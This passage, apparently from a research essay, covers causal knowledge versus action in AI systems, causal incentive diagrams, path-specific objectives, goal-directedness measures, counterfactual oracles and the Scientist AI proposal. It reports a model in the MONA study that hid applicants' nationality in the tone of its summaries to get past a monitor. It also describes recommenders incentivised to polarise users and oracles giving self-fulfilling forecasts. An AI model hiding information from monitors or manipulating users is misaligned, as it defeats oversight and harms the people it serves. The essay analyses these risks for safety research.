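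Edits to the hidden states had much less effect. The researchers edited activations at the last dozen tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reasoning, where a probe could predict fairly well how firmly the model had settled on a move. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at these tokens with those from another decision redirected 21% of choices at the layer where this worked best. Okcu and colleagues caution that the model may still use the information in ways these edits did not reach. For example, it may draw on the earlier reasoning text, which the edits left in place.

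The contrast has two consequences for the argument about danger. Finding causal information inside a model is weak evidence that the information controls what the model does. But the connection between information and action is easy to alter from outside, because anyone who can write into the model's reasoning can redirect its actions without teaching it new facts.

### How wide the gap is in a clinical case

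The largest reported gap between knowing and acting comes from medicine. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 patient vignettes to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B model. Physicians had judged that 144 of the vignettes contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The model's replies flagged 65 of these, or 45.1%. Probes on its internal activations separated the hazardous cases from the harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, and the paper subtracts 45.1% from this score to get a gap of 53 percentage points. The task is to recognise danger rather than predict the effects of actions, so it is related to causal knowledge but does not test it directly.

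Subtracting 45.1% from 98.2% mixes two different measures. The 98.2% is an AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff for flagging a case. The 45.1% is a sensitivity, the share of hazardous cases flagged once a cutoff is set. A system that ranked every case perfectly but flagged only the highest-ranked ones could have an AUROC of 100% and a sensitivity of 45%.

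A fairer comparison uses the same false alarm rate for both the probe and Qwen's replies. The replies wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases. At that rate, a probe with an AUROC of 98.2% must catch at least 88% of the hazards. If it caught fewer, its AUROC would be below 98.2% even if it did perfectly everywhere else. Qwen's replies caught 45%, so a large gap remains.

The true gap is probably smaller than either comparison suggests. Basu and colleagues trained the probes on the physicians' labels, which the model never saw, and this gave the probes an advantage. The source of the cases may have given them another. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A probe that could only tell these two sources apart would score about 83%. Also, a reply counted as flagging a hazard only if it contained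 certain keywords, so the count may have missed some of the model's adequate warnings.

As in the maze, changing the hidden states did little to correct the model's output. The best of four methods fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards and made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong.

### Toddlers, crows and a block

Psychologists had already found people who could predict an event without trying to produce it. In *Just do it?*, Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010) showed two-year-olds a block that slid along a track, apparently by itself, until it touched a base. A toy plane wired to the base then lit up and spun. After several repetitions, the block touched the base but nothing happened. Sixteen of the 18 toddlers looked towards the plane, evidently expecting it to start.

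An experimenter then gave the children the block and asked them to make the toy go. In a minute of play, none of the 16 toddlers moved the block to the base, while 10 of 16 preschoolers, aged about four, did. When prompted, 14 of the toddlers moved it there, but none of them then looked at the plane.

Small changes to the demonstration removed much of the difficulty. When the experimenter's hand seemed to push the block, 13 of 16 toddlers later expected their own action to work. When the plane was fixed directly to the base, 11 of 16 did. After hearing that "the block can make it go," 8 of 16 succeeded in one version and 10 of 16 in another, but only 1 of 16 succeeded after hearing about the block without causal words.

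Bonawitz and colleagues think the toddlers had not taken the sequence to be causal at all, although their behavior looks like causal knowledge that fails to produce action. In Pearl's terms, the children had learned P(plane | block) and had no view about P(plane | do(block)). Their failure to glance toward the plane after the prompted movement supports this reading, because a child who knew the cause and merely failed to think of the action would still expect a result once she had performed it. Their account leaves open whether toddlers have a different concept of cause or apply the adult concept to fewer events.

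Two-year-olds do act on causes when they suspect one. In *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, 13 of 16 toddlers first reached for a nearby button when a light seemed to flash for no reason, but only 6 of 16 did so when the experimenter's touch explained the flash. *Giving the Giggles* (Muentener, Friel and Schulz, 2012) again found that toddlers failed to go from prediction to intervention when the outcome was physical, but they succeeded when it was psychological. Psychological outcomes are more relevant to concerns about manipulation.

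*Of babies and birds* (Taylor, Cheke and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar test on New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild. A box released a piece of meat when a block fell onto a platform inside. The crows first caused this by accident, when they tugged at other meat attached to the block and knocked it off a ledge. In alternate trials, the block lay on the ground outside, and a crow had to pick it up and drop it through the correct hole. Five crows had 100 trials of each kind, and none ever dropped the block in. Of 22 two-year-olds given the same task with a marble as the prize, 16 succeeded, including one who had not yet seen the accident. Crows are able to make the movement, since three others learned it after about 112 trials on average when the researchers rewarded each stage.

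Taylor and colleagues concluded that the ability to create new interventions can be separate from other kinds of causal understanding. Jacobs, von Bayern and colleagues (2015), in *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, called this conclusion premature on methodological and theoretical grounds. The sample was small. A more basic weakness is that the experiment, unlike the toddler study, did not separately measure what the subjects expected. A crow could learn that pushing the block brings meat without ever noticing the platform. The crows may also have given up. Three of the five picked up the block in early tests but got no reward, and by the end none touched it.

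Other crows that had pushed a platform down with their beaks later dropped stones on it when it was out of reach. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* lists three possible explanations for this behaviour. The crows may use the stone to extend their reach and then let go of it, they may have generalised from contact with the beak to contact with other things, or they may understand that contact makes the platform collapse. Only the last explanation requires a causal concept. In a later review, Taylor (2020) described growing evidence that the species cannot reason about causal mechanisms it cannot observe. If so, the crows at the box lacked the causal knowledge, and their failure is not an example of having that knowledge without using it.

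### Learning to act from other people's experiments

Other evidence points in the opposite direction, as some systems have learned entirely from records and then acted competently at the first opportunity. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate recordings of an expert, without letting it take any actions of its own. Each recording concerned a new system of five variables, A to E, with unknown causal links. The expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to push one chosen variable as high as possible.

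In none of the training systems did D affect E, even indirectly. The agent then had to maximise E in systems where D was the strongest influence on E, and it earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value. In a harder version with ten variables, the agent received a cue about which five mattered, and it limited its experiments to those five, even in combinations that had never appeared in training.

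Lampinen and colleagues explain that this is possible because the experimenting stage can be a fixed routine, which an agent can copy. Carrying out the routine on a new system produces information about what causes what, and the second stage needs only a general method for using such results. The agent must still be able to intervene when it meets the new system.

The records were passive only in that the learner did not produce them. They showed somebody experimenting and pursuing goals, so the learner had examples of turning causal knowledge into action. The text used to train language models also contains such examples, whereas an archive of barometer readings would not. Lampinen and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict the next word, could carry experimental strategies over to new cases when given a few worked examples with explanations.

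Direct training can also produce the step that the toddlers and crows did not take. In *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020), a simulated agent watched an object bounce around a small room with three buttons, one of which opened a door. The agent then had ten moves to get out, too few to try the buttons one by one. After about 200,000 practice rounds, it usually went to the right button and then to the door. It wasn't copying the object, which had moved at random. Lansdell compares this result with the corvid findings, although the crows had far fewer attempts.

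### How quickly the gaps close

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives some idea of how quickly the strongest models are improving. Its game-like environments come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules by acting and then use them to win. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's later results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% in a run that ARC Prize verified, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

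The benchmark does not measure knowledge and action separately, so the low scores in March may reflect rules the models never discovered, rules they discovered but failed to use, or both. It does test the willingness to try unfamiliar things, which Gemma2 lacked. The two scores Mowshowitz quoted are for the same model but differ by almost 30 percentage points, so the setup around a model can matter a great deal, as it did for Gemma2 when somebody else made the first presses.

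The gaps between knowing and acting in language models look temporary. All three studies that measured one directly used models of 27 billion parameters or fewer, far behind the strongest systems of late 2026, and even in these models a forced start or a sentence of text often changed what the model did. Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to transfer to larger models. But training made even their small models explore more, and the ARC-AGI-3 results make it unlikely that the strongest models are still as reluctant to explore. A developer who relied on a model's failure to use what it knows would have to test for that failure again after every round of training and every change to the surrounding software.

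The studies still support a distinction between having causal information and acting on it, since some subjects had the information but did not act on it. But nearly all the subjects had something to gain by acting. Gemma2 was instructed to earn rewards, the maze had a goal, and the crows wanted the meat. Better skills can help such subjects act on what they know, but would not by themselves lead a forecaster to intervene if it had accurate causal knowledge and nothing to gain from intervening.

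## What gives a system a reason to intervene: causal incentive analysis

A system gains something by intervening only if its actions can change something that matters to its objective. Causal incentive analysis uses a diagram to check this, without looking inside the system. Its main definitions and theorems come from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). *Agent Incentives* uses diagrams similar to those decision analysts had long used to help people choose well, but its aim is to predict what a machine learning system would do if it learned to choose well. One example in the paper is a recommender whose designers want clicks but don't want it to manipulate users' opinions. The recommender that chooses between a neutral and a polarising post is a simplified version of this example.

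### From a causal graph to a decision problem

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph that includes decision nodes, which represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes, which represent the quantities it is supposed to maximise. An arrow into a decision node marks something the agent observes before choosing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses these diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

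In the recommender's diagram, arrows run from the post to today's click and to the user's opinion, and from her opinion to the later click. If the objective is total clicks, both clicks are utility nodes.

The arrows show which variables affect which, but not how much. A *structural causal influence model* also specifies a function for every variable except the decision, which the agent's policy determines. This kind of causal model can be used to answer counterfactual questions.

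For the recommender, suppose that three ten-sided dice determine how each user responds. On the opinion die, 1 means that either post would polarise her, 2 to 5 means that only the polarising post would, and 6 to 10 means that neither would. On the die for today's click, 1 to 5 means that she clicks on either post, and 6 means that she clicks only on the neutral one. On the die for the later click, 1 to 5 means that she clicks whether or not she is polarised, and 6 to 9 means that she clicks only if she is.

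These rules reproduce the recommender's probabilities and also determine what would have happened to the same user if she had seen the other post. A user who rolls a 3 for opinion and a 7 for the later click will click later if she sees the polarising post today, but not if she sees the neutral one.

### Wanting control and having it

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could get more expected utility by setting that variable as well as making its usual decision. In symbols, a variable X has value of control if

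max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U under g],

where π is the agent's policy and g is a new rule for determining X. The recommender can expect at most 1.20 clicks per user. If it could also polarise users directly, it would do so and then show them the neutral post, for 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 clicks. The user's opinion therefore has value of control.

This concept overstates what an agent will try to do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation even if it had no way to bring that about. The paper therefore defines a narrower concept, which Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive*, that also requires the agent to be able to influence the variable.

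The definition uses a counterfactual inside another counterfactual. Let X(d) be the value that X would have had if the agent had chosen d. Let U(X(d)) be the utility if X took that value while everything else went as it does under the agent's actual choice. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

E[U(X(d)) | obs] ≠ E[U | obs],

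where "obs" is what the agent observes before it chooses. In an informal version by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, there is an incentive to control X.

When the objective is total clicks, the optimal choice is the polarising post, with 1.20 expected clicks. If the user saw that post but had the opinion she would have had after the neutral one, she would click today with probability 0.5 and later with probability 0.54, for a total of 1.04. The two sides of the formula differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The recommender gains 0.16 clicks through the post's effect on her opinion, which is more than the 0.1 clicks it loses today by showing the polarising post.

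An optimal agent does not always act on such an incentive. If the polarising post polarised only 30% of users, it would yield 1.12 clicks, and the agent would do better to show the neutral post, which would yield 1.14. The incentive would remain, because the neutral post combined with the opinions that the polarising post produces would yield 1.22. But the agent could produce those opinions only by showing the polarising post, which would lose more clicks today than it would gain later.

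Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. The proof that this chain is necessary is short. If no chain leads from the decision to X, changing the decision would not change X, and if no chain leads from X to a utility node, changing X would not change the utility. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal.

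For the other half, suppose such a chain exists. Let the decision be 0 or 1, and let each later node on the chain copy the one before it, so that the agent gets a utility of 1 only by choosing 1. Holding X at the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0 then reduces the utility to 0.

This second half shows only that some set of functions on those arrows produces an incentive, which is what "admits" means. A particular model *has* the incentive only if its own functions and probabilities satisfy the inequality. Suppose each post polarised 30% of users, though not the same users. The diagram would still admit an incentive on opinion, but the recommender would not have one, because neither post would raise the expected number of later clicks.

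A missing path therefore rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Carey notes in his Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), that nobody has yet established how often the incentives a graph admits are actually present. The graph also does not show how strong they are.

### The same facts under three objectives

The recommender's choice can change even if every causal fact stays the same.

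| Objective | Neutral post | Polarising post | Path through opinion to utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's clicks | 0.60 | 0.50 | No |
| Total clicks | 1.14 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Total clicks, with opinion held at its value under the neutral post | 1.14 | 1.04 | No |

The polarising post is the better choice only under the middle objective. When only today's clicks count, the later click is no longer a utility node, so the path through opinion doesn't reach anything the recommender is supposed to maximise.

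The last objective keeps the later click but ignores the recommender's effect on it through opinion. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this kind of objective, called a *path-specific objective*, for "delicate" parts of the world. A variable is delicate if a reward for it is hard to write and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are a likely example, since few people would trust a company to specify which ones its users should have.

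To build such an objective, the designers pick a default action and work out what value the delicate variable would have after it. They then score every available action as if the variable had that value. The objective thus uses the same nested counterfactual that the definition uses as a test. The later click now adds 0.54 to the score whichever post the recommender shows, so the posts' scores differ only in today's clicks.

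The choice of default can greatly affect what the agent does. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and an ordinary optimal agent pushes him into the river. If the designers set the default for the person's position to "on the path", the agent treats the short path as worthless and takes the long one. If he then falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to his real position but no longer has a reason to change it. If the designers had set the default to "in the river", the agent would have preferred the short path from the start.

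The designers also need their own causal model. They have to decide which variables exist, which are delicate and how the delicate ones would have developed under the default. Experiments usually can't settle this when effects unfold over several steps, because nobody can show a user one post and then observe her with the opinion that another post would have given her. A simulator can produce that combination. Without one, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest estimating how the delicate variable tends to change by itself, or freezing it at its starting value.

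Carey adds that the designers could instead use the agent's own causal model, if they could extract it. Richens and Everitt's theorem gives some hope of this for very robust agents, but Carey points out that the knowledge may be spread across millions of weights. Either way, someone needs more causal knowledge to remove the incentive to manipulate.

Removing an incentive to influence something also doesn't remove the influence. If 65% of users clicked on the polarising post today instead of 50%, all three objectives would favour it, and users would become polarised as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. In their simulated recommender, users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users'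 preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift.

One alternative is to penalise the recommender for any change in opinion. Carey observes that this creates an instrumental control incentive where there may have been none, because the recommender would gain by keeping people's opinions near the baseline, even when something else was changing them.

### Knowledge without an incentive, and an incentive without knowledge

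The recommender that counts only today's clicks may have the correct value for every probability in the example. It could correctly report that the polarising post will polarise half of its viewers and that polarised users click more, yet still have no instrumental control incentive on their opinions. The criterion for this incentive makes precise the assumption about goals that premise 4 of the five-step argument needs.

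A system can also have an instrumental control incentive on a variable it doesn't represent, because the definition depends on the objective and how the world works. Suppose a company shows each of two posts to half of its users for a month, and a script then keeps the post that earned more clicks in total. The script stores two numbers and has no representation of opinion. But its choice affects total clicks through users' opinions, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion, and with enough users the script will settle on the polarising post.

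Carey separates incentives from intent by applying his definition of intent to a model of the agent's beliefs instead of to the real environment. In one version, an agent intends to influence a variable if a worse option would have been at least as good as the chosen one, had the chosen option's effect on that variable been guaranteed either way. By this definition, a recommender with accurate beliefs intends to influence users' opinions. If users were going to end up with the opinions the polarising post produces whichever post they saw, the neutral post would yield 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.30 clicks, more than the polarising post's 1.20. The script has no beliefs about opinion, so it has the incentive without the intent.

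The path criterion covers two of the four senses of "capacity to plan". The part of the path from the decision to the variable represents the ability to act, and the part from the variable to utility represents a reason to act. The criterion leaves out holding the information and computing the plan because the analysis assumes an optimal policy. That assumption is harmless with two posts, but in the harder planning problems the analysis may find an incentive for a strategy that no real system could find.

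### Whether trained systems follow the diagram

A trained system may not pursue the objective its developers wrote down, so an incentive in the diagram might have little to do with its behaviour. The best evidence that these incentives are connected to behaviour comes from experiments that change the diagram but keep the task the same.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to process invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the first step. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, which gave the model an incentive to hide that information in the rewritten text.

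Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for the reward that follows the second step, so the diagram has a path from the rewriting through the later decision to utility. A model trained this way learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then decided accordingly. The alternative, MONA, gives each step credit only for its own immediate reward, which removes the path. Models trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect their performance.

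In a further test, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, then scored the summary by the result. This restored a path from the summary through a decision to the reward, and the model went back to encoding nationality. As the criterion predicts, the model encoded nationality only when the path was present, even though it was the same model and had the information throughout.

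Farquhar, Varma and colleagues do not treat this as a guarantee. They prove that the MONA agent has no control incentive on later states and rewards. The agent still has one on the approval it gets for the current step, so it may gain by misleading whoever gives the approval. They also warn that if developers instil a character in a model, the model may pursue strategies that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

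The link is weaker when the objective comes from a prompt. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) varied the incentives of frontier models in six tasks. Incentives built into the structure of a task, such as winning or losing a committee contest, changed behaviour, but stating an incentive in the prompt was not enough to make a model act on it. For GPT-5.5, the measured effect of the incentive was among the largest of any model in one task (a slope of −0.341) and almost zero in another (0.001).

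Models also respond differently to the same instructions. In *CogManip* (2026), researchers told models to prioritize certain outcomes, such as steering the user towards an option or making her more dependent. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its mix of manipulative strategies and used more emotional control, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed. A diagram based on the instructions would be the same for both models.

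A defender of the method can answer that such a diagram has the wrong utility node, because GPT-5.4's training gave it other objectives that outweigh the prompt. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem. This answer is probably right, but it makes the method harder to use on language models, because developers know what reward they used in training but can't be as sure what objective the model learned from it.

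### Drawing the right diagram

Analysts can draw more than one diagram of a system even when they know its objective. Carey takes an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, about a system that learns to estimate the future reward of each action in each situation and always picks the action with the highest score. The analyst can model the same behaviour in two ways. If the analyst treats the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, a path runs from the action through the next state to the reward, so there may be an incentive to control the next state. If the analyst treats only the part that picks the highest score as the agent, its utility is the score, and the next state is a side effect.

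The choice matters for the recommender because Everitt and colleagues suggest a remedy that looks much like the second diagram. Instead of rewarding the recommender for real clicks, the designers reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The diagram then has no path through the user's real opinion. But if the model learned from ordinary records of total clicks, it will predict about 1.14 for the neutral post and 1.20 for the polarising one, and the recommender will polarise users just as before, as Everitt and colleagues warn. The remedy works only if the model predicts what the user would click on with her original opinions, and nobody can verify that from the diagram alone.

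Defenders of the method point out that designers often know the causal structure because they chose the objective and built the agent's connections to the world. This is convincing for a recommender's reward but less so for its users' psychology. Carey suggests that a more fundamental test of which variables count as decisions could make the method depend less on the analyst, but he expects some dependence to remain.

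Most of the theorems also assume a single decision. Real agents make many, and whether one decision carries an incentive can depend on the others. Carey illustrates this with a lock whose combination is 9, 9. The agent has an incentive to control the second digit if it has set the first to 9, but not if it has set the first to 8, because then no second digit will open the lock.

Carey proves that an analyst can still examine one decision at a time by treating the others as chance events. If the diagram then has no path through a variable, the decision has no instrumental control incentive on that variable, whatever policies the agent follows for its other decisions. This guarantee may fail when several agents adapt to one another. In an example from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, an adversary becomes more cautious on learning that an agent has more information. The adversary's policy changes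 in response to the agent's, through a route that might not appear in the original graph.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

If the trained objective is uncertain, researchers can try to measure how strongly a model pursues a given goal. An earlier proposal was to ask how well the hypothesis that a system is maximising some utility predicts its behaviour. The difficulty is that a weak system may fail at a goal it is pursuing as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model with what it could achieve if it made full use of its own abilities:

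goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimetres on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18, and its actual towers average 17. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3, because it achieves 2 of the 3 centimetres it could gain over random choice. To estimate the height that full use of a model's abilities would give, the researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure a single block with a noisy instrument, then simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size.

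Most of the models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, were not fully goal-directed. They measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements and then continued without taking them, much as Gemma2 computed the right button and pressed another. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

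The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues say it does not measure goals a model acquired in training, which are the ones that matter most when the prompt is harmless.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. Their example is a mouse in a maze that may or may not be looking for cheese. If there is no cheese, random wandering is as good as any other strategy, so a cheese-seeking mouse and an aimless one look alike. If there is cheese, the mouse's goal could be to get this piece, to get any cheese or just to stop being hungry. With a second mouse in the maze, each one's best move depends on its guess about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. They conclude that a goal-directedness score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

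They are right that the answer depends on the model, as Christiano's example also shows. But many safety questions are narrower than the ones they raise. A company could test whether a recommender shows the polarising post because of the post's effect on opinion without settling what the recommender's goal is. It could retrain the recommender in a simulation where opinion no longer affects clicks and see whether its choice changes.

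Other researchers look for goals inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal representations of an agent in a grid world, on the grounds that no established method can reliably attribute goals from behaviour. The agent's moves broadly matched its internal map, which recorded the positions of the agent and the goal only roughly.

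*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a language model for programming, two to four subtasks to carry out in order. They found 122 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, whose output encoded the next subtask. They could turn this output into a correct description of the subtask more than 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began the code for it. When they inserted the output into the model as it processed an unfinished program in another language, the model carried out the same operation there about 87% of the time. Another language model judged success and counted partial matches.

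A language model of this kind can't carry an internal state forward indefinitely as it writes. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it instead repeatedly rereads the task description, compares it with the progress so far and works on what remains. When they changed what the 122 heads read from the description halfway through a subtask, the model switched to a different one, which supports this proposal. All these goals came from the prompt, so the experiments don't show what a model would pursue without instructions. They suggest that, for goals given in a prompt, editing a few lines of text could replace a harmless objective with a harmful one without changing the model's causal knowledge.

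## Systems built to answer causal questions without acting

A recommender that optimises only for today's clicks can have accurate information about how its posts polarise people and still gain nothing from polarising them. Some researchers want the same to hold for a general-purpose system, which would answer causal questions about medicine, markets or politics as accurately as possible without choosing any answer for its effects. This is difficult because people read the answers and act on them, even though asking what would happen is different from asking somebody to make it happen.

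### Oracles whose answers nobody reads

In older texts, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. Much of the early work, such as a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, was about how to confine a superintelligent oracle, but confinement does little good if the answers cause the harm.

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month, but if an oracle publishes a forecast above 20%, depositors will rush to withdraw their money and the chance will rise to 99%. The designers penalise the oracle by the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. A forecast of 5% has an expected penalty of 0.0475, and a forecast of 99% has one of 0.0099. An oracle that minimises its expected penalty will therefore forecast 99%, setting off the withdrawals that make failure almost certain.

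In 2017, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the *counterfactual oracle* to avoid this problem. A random draw erases a small share of the oracle's answers before anyone reads them, and an automatic system later scores only the erased ones. An erased forecast can't frighten depositors, so the bank fails in 5% of the scored cases whatever the oracle wrote, and 5% is the best forecast. The oracle has to answer before the draw, so it gives the same forecast whether or not the answer is erased. In a causal influence diagram, no path would run from the answer through its readers to the score.

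The oracle's answers describe what would happen if nobody read them. This is adequate for a warning that a dam will probably burst, but less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen after the answer is announced. The scheme also depends on the oracle treating each question separately. If it maximised its total score over many questions, it could gain by giving readers an answer that made later questions easier.

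### The Scientist AI

A counterfactual oracle may still be a powerful optimiser that gains nothing from influencing its readers. Yoshua Bengio's group wants to train a system that never acquires goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) called this system the Scientist AI and gave it two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They wanted it to help scientists, check the actions that other AI systems propose, and assist in building safer successors. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later published a mathematical analysis of the predictor at the centre of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

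They trace the unplanned goals of current models to two stages of training. Learning to continue human text teaches a model to imitate people, probably including their drives. Reinforcement learning from human ratings then rewards the model for its effect on the raters. The design addresses each stage separately, but both remedies depend on what the predictor is supposed to compute.

The predictor deals in statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Given a context x and a statement y, it returns a probability Q(y | x). The target for that number is the Bayesian posterior,

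Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records and P₀ is the *prior*, a starting distribution over causal models that could, for example, favour those with short descriptions. The data shift weight towards the models that explain them best, and the answer averages over whatever remains plausible. Suppose a theory on which a drug cures 80% of patients ends up with a weight of 0.75, and a rival on which it cures 40% has the other 0.25. The right answer is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. A human scientist might run a trial to find out which theory is correct. The Scientist AI, as Fornasiere and colleagues describe it, has no drive to do so and simply averages.

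Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, not on any preference about the results. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong if the data are misleading or too few.

The proposed remedy for imitation is to attribute statements to their sources, a step called *epistemic contextualization*. Most training records would take the form "this source said X on this date". Only direct measurements, the output of computations and proved statements would appear as plain facts. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. That record is true, but the predictor would have to work out separately whether the claim is true.

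Suppose a chemical has a 50% chance of being safe. Its manufacturer would call it safe 90% of the time if it was and 80% of the time if it wasn't. An independent laboratory would call it safe 90% of the time if it was and 10% of the time if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the manufacturer's statement raises the probability of safety to only 53%, while the laboratory's raises it to 90%. Ten thousand copies of the manufacturer's press release should add almost no further evidence, but a model trained to continue text would become more likely to repeat the claim after training on them.

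A predictor trained mostly on records of who said what might learn only to predict what people say. So whenever a record contains a claim X, a component called the Explainer must include the truth of X among the hidden variables that might account for the record. Training then has to give "X is true" a probability separate from the probability that someone says X. Bengio and colleagues expect such facts to dominate the predictor's explanations, because one fact can account for what many people say in many places. They treat this as an assumption that needs testing. The Explainer also proposes steps of reasoning, and misleading steps do little harm if the predictor evaluates each one accurately.

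The remedy for reinforcement learning is *consequence-invariant training*, in which nothing in the training objective, the updates or the choice of which version to keep may reward or penalise a predictor for the effects of its answers. MONA, which stopped a model hiding nationality in loan summaries, removed credit for later rewards but still rewarded each step according to somebody's approval. Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for approval too. It also forbids developers from keeping a version on the grounds that its forecasts led to better results for customers. They can record what happened after a release, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

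The predictor may still learn to predict the effects of actions, including its own answers. Bengio and colleagues express the difference with relabellings of the future. Let σ be a relabelling that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a coin that somebody will toss after release. Let σQ be the predictor obtained from Q by applying that swap to every question. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

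ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁),

where ν gives the probability of each update from step t − 1 to step t. A training process that favoured predictors whose answers led to heads would violate this equation. Bengio and colleagues admit that it's hard to certify by watching a system from outside, and they have yet to work out exactly how it relates to the plain-language rule.

Any agency that users need goes into a *scaffold*, ordinary program code that calls the predictor and follows criteria that people can inspect. One part of the scaffold, the guardrail, uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a harm of probability p, compared with withholding it. If an answer would raise the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the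 answer. The scaffold therefore selects for consequences, but it does so by a rule that a person wrote down.

### The safety bound

Even if training aims at an honest predictor, it might stop at a dangerous one or pass through one on the way. Bengio and colleagues try to bound the chance of this. They fix a harmful event H, chosen by the designers. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, compared with never answering, by more than a set amount. The probability of that increase comes from the honest posterior, because nobody has access to the truth itself. Then, at every step of training,

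P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The definitions of the two factors group all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors in a band. If one random predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the bound is one in a million. If training can make them a billion times more common, the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

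The proof is short. The trained predictor always lies in some band, its chance of being dangerous there is at most C_bad × R_shell, and averaging over the bands can't raise that maximum. The main question is therefore whether C_bad and R_shell are small.

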